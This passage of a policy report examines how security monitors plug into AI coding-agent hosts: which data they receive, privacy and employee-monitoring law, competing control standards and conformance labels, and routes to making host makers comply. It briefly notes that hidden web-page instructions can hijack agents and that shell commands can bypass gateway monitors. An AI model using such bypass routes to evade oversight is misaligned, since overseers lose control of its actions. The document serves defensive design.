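These duties apply even if the data never leaves the company, whereas the consent rule in *AARTS* applies only when an engine sends data out. The requirement to collect no more than necessary would also make it hard for an employer to justify collecting every prompt through the full-prompt event if the monitor only checks package names.

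Courts and national laws also limit how employers monitor staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose company had read his messages, partly because its courts hadn't established whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring would go. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of the works council, which represents employees, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

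US federal law is looser. Employers can generally monitor work systems if employees consent, and many obtain that consent through a workplace policy. Some states also require notice. New York, for example, requires private employers to notify new employees in writing of electronic monitoring and obtain an acknowledgement.

A better rule for workplaces would make the employer responsible for the decision and require it to tell employees which fields the monitor receives, who can read them and how long the vendor keeps them. Explicit consent could remain the rule for individuals.

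### Full content, selected fields or hashes

How much a monitor needs depends on what it has to detect. The table runs from the least private option to the most private.

| What leaves the machine | Known malicious package | Package the model invented | Hidden instructions in a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt and tool call | Detectable | Detectable unless other text also names the package | Often detectable |
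| The command | Detectable | Detectable only as a new package | Not detectable |
| Package name, and whether the user typed it | Detectable | Detectable if the host's answer is right | Not detectable |
| Hash of the package name | Detectable | Detectable only as new, if the service has hashes for the whole registry | Not detectable |

Sending only the command can still expose private data, because commands can contain passwords. Hashes can also reveal package names. The names are public, so a lookup service can hash every name in the registry and find the one that matches.

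Sending only the start of the hash is more private. Suppose a registry has 4 million packages and the engine sends the first 16 bits, which have 65,536 possible values, so about 61 packages share each value. The service returns its records for all the packages that match, and the engine picks out `quick-auth-utils` on the developer's machine. The service learns only that the agent wanted one of about 61 packages.

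Gen's monitor, Sage, keeps file contents, commands and source code on the machine and uses outside services to look up web addresses and packages. Users can turn both lookups off. Gen Digital lists web addresses and package hashes among the data Sage sends, while Help Net Security reports that Sage hashes the addresses too. The difference matters because a full address can contain a document's name or a private access code.

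The third row of the table would suit the invented package well. The host could search the conversation and send the monitor one extra fact, that the user never typed the package's name. The monitor could then apply its rule without reading any of the conversation, but it could not check the host's answer. In general, a monitor has to trust the host more when the host discloses less.

Running the engine on the developer's machine avoids much of this trade-off, since the engine can read everything there and send out only partial hashes. The company then has to trust that the vendor's next update won't send more, though it can limit the damage by controlling where the engine may connect. *Security model* describes a Claude Code setting for this, a list of web addresses that hooks may contact. The list covers only hooks that send their events straight to a web address. A hook that runs a script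 can open its own connection, which the company would have to block at the network.

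## Who would set the standard and make hosts follow it

Rules on privacy, signatures and verdicts only protect people once host makers implement them. AARTS, the Agent Control Standard, AARM and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification each have a different owner, and no owner can make another company's host comply. Three other bodies have more host makers as participants or more public authority, but they work on other things.

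| Body | Legal form | Project | Who decides | Status | Makers of major hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen | Company | AARTS | The draft's authors | Version 0.1 | None known |
| OWASP | Nonprofit | Agent Control Standard | Contributors, led at launch by Zenity staff | Published; core still changing in June | None known |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Nonprofit | AARM | A working group | Version 1.0 | None in its registry |
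| Microsoft | Company | Agent Control Specification | Microsoft | Public preview | Microsoft itself |
| NIST | US government agency | AI Agent Standards Initiative | The agency, after public comment | Research and voluntary guidance | Can comment |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Project of the nonprofit OASIS | Security guidance | A board of sponsors | Publishing guidance | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were founding sponsors |
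| Agentic AI Foundation | Part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation | MCP, goose and AGENTS.md | A board of members, with maintainers for each project | Operating since December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft |

### Who owns the four specifications

Gen has the loosest arrangement. The AARTS draft makes its original authors interim stewards, who review proposed changes and give written reasons for accepting or closing them. They promise to hand control to an elected body or an established standards organisation once enough people use the draft, but a host maker may want a neutral owner before adopting it. The draft also defers patent commitments, which a large company's lawyers would probably ask for before its engineers built anything.

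The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced on 2 September that Zenity had donated the Agent Control Standard to it. The project reports more than 30,000 members, but this figure counts members on LinkedIn, so it's a poor guide to who will implement the standard. The announcement quotes executives from six security companies and nobody from a major host maker.

AARM came from Vanta, a compliance software company, which donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance on 30 April (Errico, 2026, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*). Errico coined the name at Vanta and still leads the technical work. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* lists four co-chairs, including Errico and Chris Hughes, who writes Resilient Cyber and works at Zenity, a vendor behind another specification. The working group is open to vendors, buyers and researchers.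 AARM (2026) describes version 1.0 as stable and includes plans for a second version that covers several agents working together.

Microsoft has tried to find a neutral home for the toolkit that contains its specification. In April 2026, before the specification came out, one of the toolkit's maintainers offered it to the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (imran-siddique, 2026, *Propose Agent Governance Toolkit for Sandbox stage*). The discussion that followed shows how hard it is for a company's project to become a shared one. Entry requires at least three maintainers from at least two organisations. A reviewer called the submission misleading, partly because of how it described its maintainers, and imran-siddique then corrected the list to three people, all from Microsoft. A later revision named six maintainers from four organisations.

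The reviewer also noticed that Microsoft had offered the same toolkit to the Agentic AI Foundation and pointed out that a project can join only one foundation. imran-siddique replied that Microsoft wanted to hear from both foundations. The proposal was still open in May.

### Where the host makers already meet

The Agentic AI Foundation has the best membership for a host contract. *Linux Foundation launches Agentic AI open standards hub* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as founding contributors, and Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft among the members. SecurityBrief US reports that membership reached 146 and that the chair of the board works at Amazon Web Services. The foundation looks after MCP and AGENTS.md, a convention for giving coding agents instructions about a project. It also looks after goose, an agent host that Block started, so the foundation could try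 out a contract on one of its own projects.

Host makers also helped found the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024. Its guidance includes a catalogue of nearly 40 threats to MCP, according to Zenity, which has since joined the coalition. NIST, the US standards agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity.

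None of these three bodies appears to have published an interface that lets an outside monitor block a host's actions. The Linux Foundation has taken on one related project, TRACE, a standard for verifiable evidence about running agents. *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* (Kovacs, 2026) lists AMD, Intel and Microsoft among TRACE's developers. Because TRACE provides evidence, it is closer to the proposals for common records than to a host contract.

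### What vendors and host makers stand to gain

Security vendors have an interest in a host contract because it would save them from maintaining a connector for every host and give them data that some hosts do not currently expose. A contract that leaves detection to a separate engine also creates demand for engines, which Gen and Zenity sell.

The vendors also have a reasonable public case. A company that uses three agent hosts wants one set of rules across all of them, and no host maker has much reason to protect a rival's product. A shared interface would also let customers replace a bad monitor without replacing their agents, which would put more pressure on vendors to perform. The vendors' commercial interest is a reason to check their evidence, but the host makers' own documentation shows the differences between hosts.

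Host makers would do most of the work, since they would have to build the events, keep them stable while the product changes every few weeks, and answer complaints when a slow monitor stalls an agent. Sending full prompts to another company also creates privacy risks, and a hijacked monitor could do a lot of damage. A maker could reasonably offer a narrow hook for tool calls and refuse the rest.

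Some makers also sell their own controls. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* introduced Foundry Safety, which combines runtime controls, safety tests and a view of whether every agent in a company has the required controls. A customer who is happy with this has less need for an outside monitor. Microsoft's position is mixed, though, because it also publishes a specification that other companies can use for free.

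Futurum Group concludes that host makers are unlikely to accept a common control layer. In its view, MCP spread because platforms could share a way of communicating without weakening their competitive positions. Hooks, however, control what an agent may do, and the lists of agents, policies and audit logs around them help platforms keep their customers. Futurum Group cites Microsoft's release of its own, incompatible specification as early evidence.

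That prediction is probably right about company-wide agent registries and management consoles, but it is less convincing for hooks. Most of the coding agents in the *agentseam* comparison already let an outside program block a tool call, and some read hook files written for Claude Code. The agents' makers can still change or remove a hook whenever they like, and a standard would restrict that freedom.

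### What a conformance claim means today

AARM has the most developed system for conformance claims, and its label is the one a buyer is most likely to see. "Aligned" means a company says it works on the same problem, and requires no testing. "Conformant" means the working group has approved evidence that a product meets the requirements.

According to AARM's *Conformance Requirements*, an applicant completes the testing protocol, collects evidence for each requirement, engages with the working group, runs the product with real agents, and submits the package. A report follows within 14 days. Errico adds that the applicant must have a recognised security certification, such as SOC 2 Type II, and commit to continued benchmarking.

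At first, Errico conducted the reviews on calls with vendors. As the queue grew, AARM began using an AI to interview vendors, which takes about an hour. For example, if a vendor claims to keep signed receipts, the AI asks which system produces them and who owns that system. It accepts a "yes" only with a screenshot or document. The working group still makes the final decision.

Few products have passed:

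| Source and date | Conformant | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Errico, April 2026 | 3: Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal | Up to 39 others in a registry of 42 companies |
| AARM's home page, undated | 5 | Not given |
| AARM's registry, undated | Not counted here | 57 |
| Airia, August 2026 | "Fewer than 10" | Not given |

All five products on AARM's home page are controls that customers add to their agents. Most of the 57 aligned entries in AARM's *Builder Registry* are also security products, though a few offer their own agent platforms. None comes from the maker of a major coding agent, so no major coding agent is a conformant host. This is partly because AARM's requirements are for controllers.

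The label is still useful because it shows that a vendor had to produce evidence for each claim and that someone outside the company read it. Errico writes that applicants who expected to pass have instead received lists of gaps.

AARM's process is less independent than SOC 2, the audit that many business customers demand from software companies, so Airia (2026) goes too far in comparing the two. An independent accounting firm carries out a SOC 2 audit, whereas AARM applicants run the tests themselves and the working group reads the results. Applicants are also expected to take part in the community that judges them. AARM openly describes the process as community-verified, with no proprietary certification body.

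The evidence is weakest on the first requirement, that no action may bypass the control, because a screenshot of a product blocking one forbidden command doesn't show that the agent had no other way to run it. Airia states that its gateway intercepts every action an agent starts, but commands in a host's built-in shell can bypass a gateway. AARM accepts gateways as one of its four architectures, while Errico rules out a kernel monitor on its own because it lacks the context for some decisions. A product can therefore qualify even if it covers few of the paths in guardscope's analysis, as long as it has enough context about the actions it does receive.

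A buyer should ask which hosts and versions the vendor tested its controller on, because a controller that passed on one host could still miss web searches or cloud sessions on another. An outside laboratory that ran the same scripted actions on each combination of host and controller would provide much better evidence, but no such programme appears to exist for agents.

### What could make hosts comply

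#### Voluntary convergence

Host makers are already adopting similar hooks. According to Resilient Cyber, the makers of the major coding-agent platforms independently concluded that instructions to the model aren't enough. Setting a standard this way is fast and needs no committee, but it favours whatever the most popular host already does. The tool-call hook therefore spreads, while fields that no host offers, such as the origin of a package name, don't.

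#### Buyers' contracts

Large customers can ask for more. A bank choosing a coding agent for 5,000 developers could put terms like these in the contract:

- The host waits for the monitor's reply before every tool call, in the editor, the terminal and the cloud.
- An administrator can make failed checks block the action, and developers can't remove the monitor.
- The maker gives 60 days' notice before changing the format of an event or reply.
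- The maker runs an agreed set of tests on each release and gives the bank the results.

A single bank may not have enough leverage to get all four. Several banks using the same wording would have more, and the maker could satisfy them all with one piece of work. A published standard helps with this even before any host adopts it, because buyers can cite its sections instead of each writing their own requirements. They would have to choose the sections carefully, because a contract that required only "AARTS Basic", for example, would get a host that reports tool calls but not the user's request.

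#### Government purchasing

Governments can do the same with bigger budgets. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use products validated under a federal standard, and accredited laboratories do the testing. Companies accept the expense because they want to sell to federal agencies, and private customers then benefit from the same tests. A similar rule for agents would need a finished specification and a test that laboratories could run. The host contracts have neither yet, so a purchasing rule written now would probably have to use general wording about logs and human control.

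#### Regulation

Futurum Group thinks only regulation could overcome the platforms' incentives. It points to SAML and OAuth, two standards for signing in and granting access, which it says became universal because compliance rules left companies no choice. That seems to overstate the role of regulation, because customers also wanted one login for many applications, and website owners wanted to connect to accounts on other sites.

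The existing rules are also much less specific than a host contract. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems and, where appropriate, interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

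A host maker could meet these duties with its own log file and its own stop button, because neither article requires an interface for another company's monitor. The duties also apply only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, so they usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding assistant. The launch release for the Agent Control Standard presents the standard as the missing implementation of rules like these. Adopting it could help a company comply, but it isn't the only way to do so.

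Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. If a future harmonised standard on logging or oversight included a monitoring interface, host makers would have a legal reason to build it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may matter more for coding agents, because it covers most software products regardless of use. From December 2027, its security requirements include "recording and monitoring relevant internal activity" where the maker's risk assessment shows that this applies. This requirement would support a standard for common records more than one for outside control. Users must also be able to opt out, which could conflict with an employer's wish to keep a monitor running.

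In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" that don't perform as intended. The framework is voluntary, and it leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation.

#### Competition law

Competition law could help if a host maker gave its own monitor better access than rival monitors, which was the main complaint about Windows. But an equal-access rule can only give rivals access to events that the maker's own product already uses, so it wouldn't help if the host doesn't produce the event they need.

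Competition law would also be hard to apply at present, because duties to deal with rivals usually fall on dominant companies, and customers can choose among many coding agents. The EU's Digital Markets Act gives outsiders access to features of designated operating systems and virtual assistants, but an agent host would first have to come within its scope.

Of these routes, buyers' contracts look the most promising for the next year or two. They can build on hooks that hosts already have, and they don't require new legislation or a finding of market dominance. But they serve large customers first, and individual developers benefit only if the host's maker ships the same interface to everyone.

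### What would count as success

Donations, member counts and conformance badges don't show that a monitor works on a host. Better evidence would be a named, widely used host whose normal release includes the interface, with public test results for that version. Futurum Group similarly suggests looking at whether major agent frameworks include the Agent Control Standard's hooks themselves or leave customers to maintain a wrapper. As of June 2026, LangGraph, AutoGen and Anthropic's Agent SDK had not included the hooks.

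The IETF has long required at least two independent implementations that work together before it makes a specification a full Internet Standard. For agents, the equivalent would be two monitors from different companies that connect to the same host without host-specific code and both stop a scripted install of `quick-auth-utils`. The next step would be to move both monitors, unchanged, to a host from another maker. One monitor working with one host wouldn't be enough, because the two could share the same mistake, as the first adapters for the Agent Control Standard and their example guardian did.

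Vendors could try this without permission because goose and Gemini CLI are open-source. Gen or Zenity could write the interface for one of them, publish the test results and submit the code. If the maintainers accepted it and the monitors still worked after several releases, that would be good evidence against Futurum Group's prediction. If they refused, their reasons would at least show which parts of the contract host makers object to.
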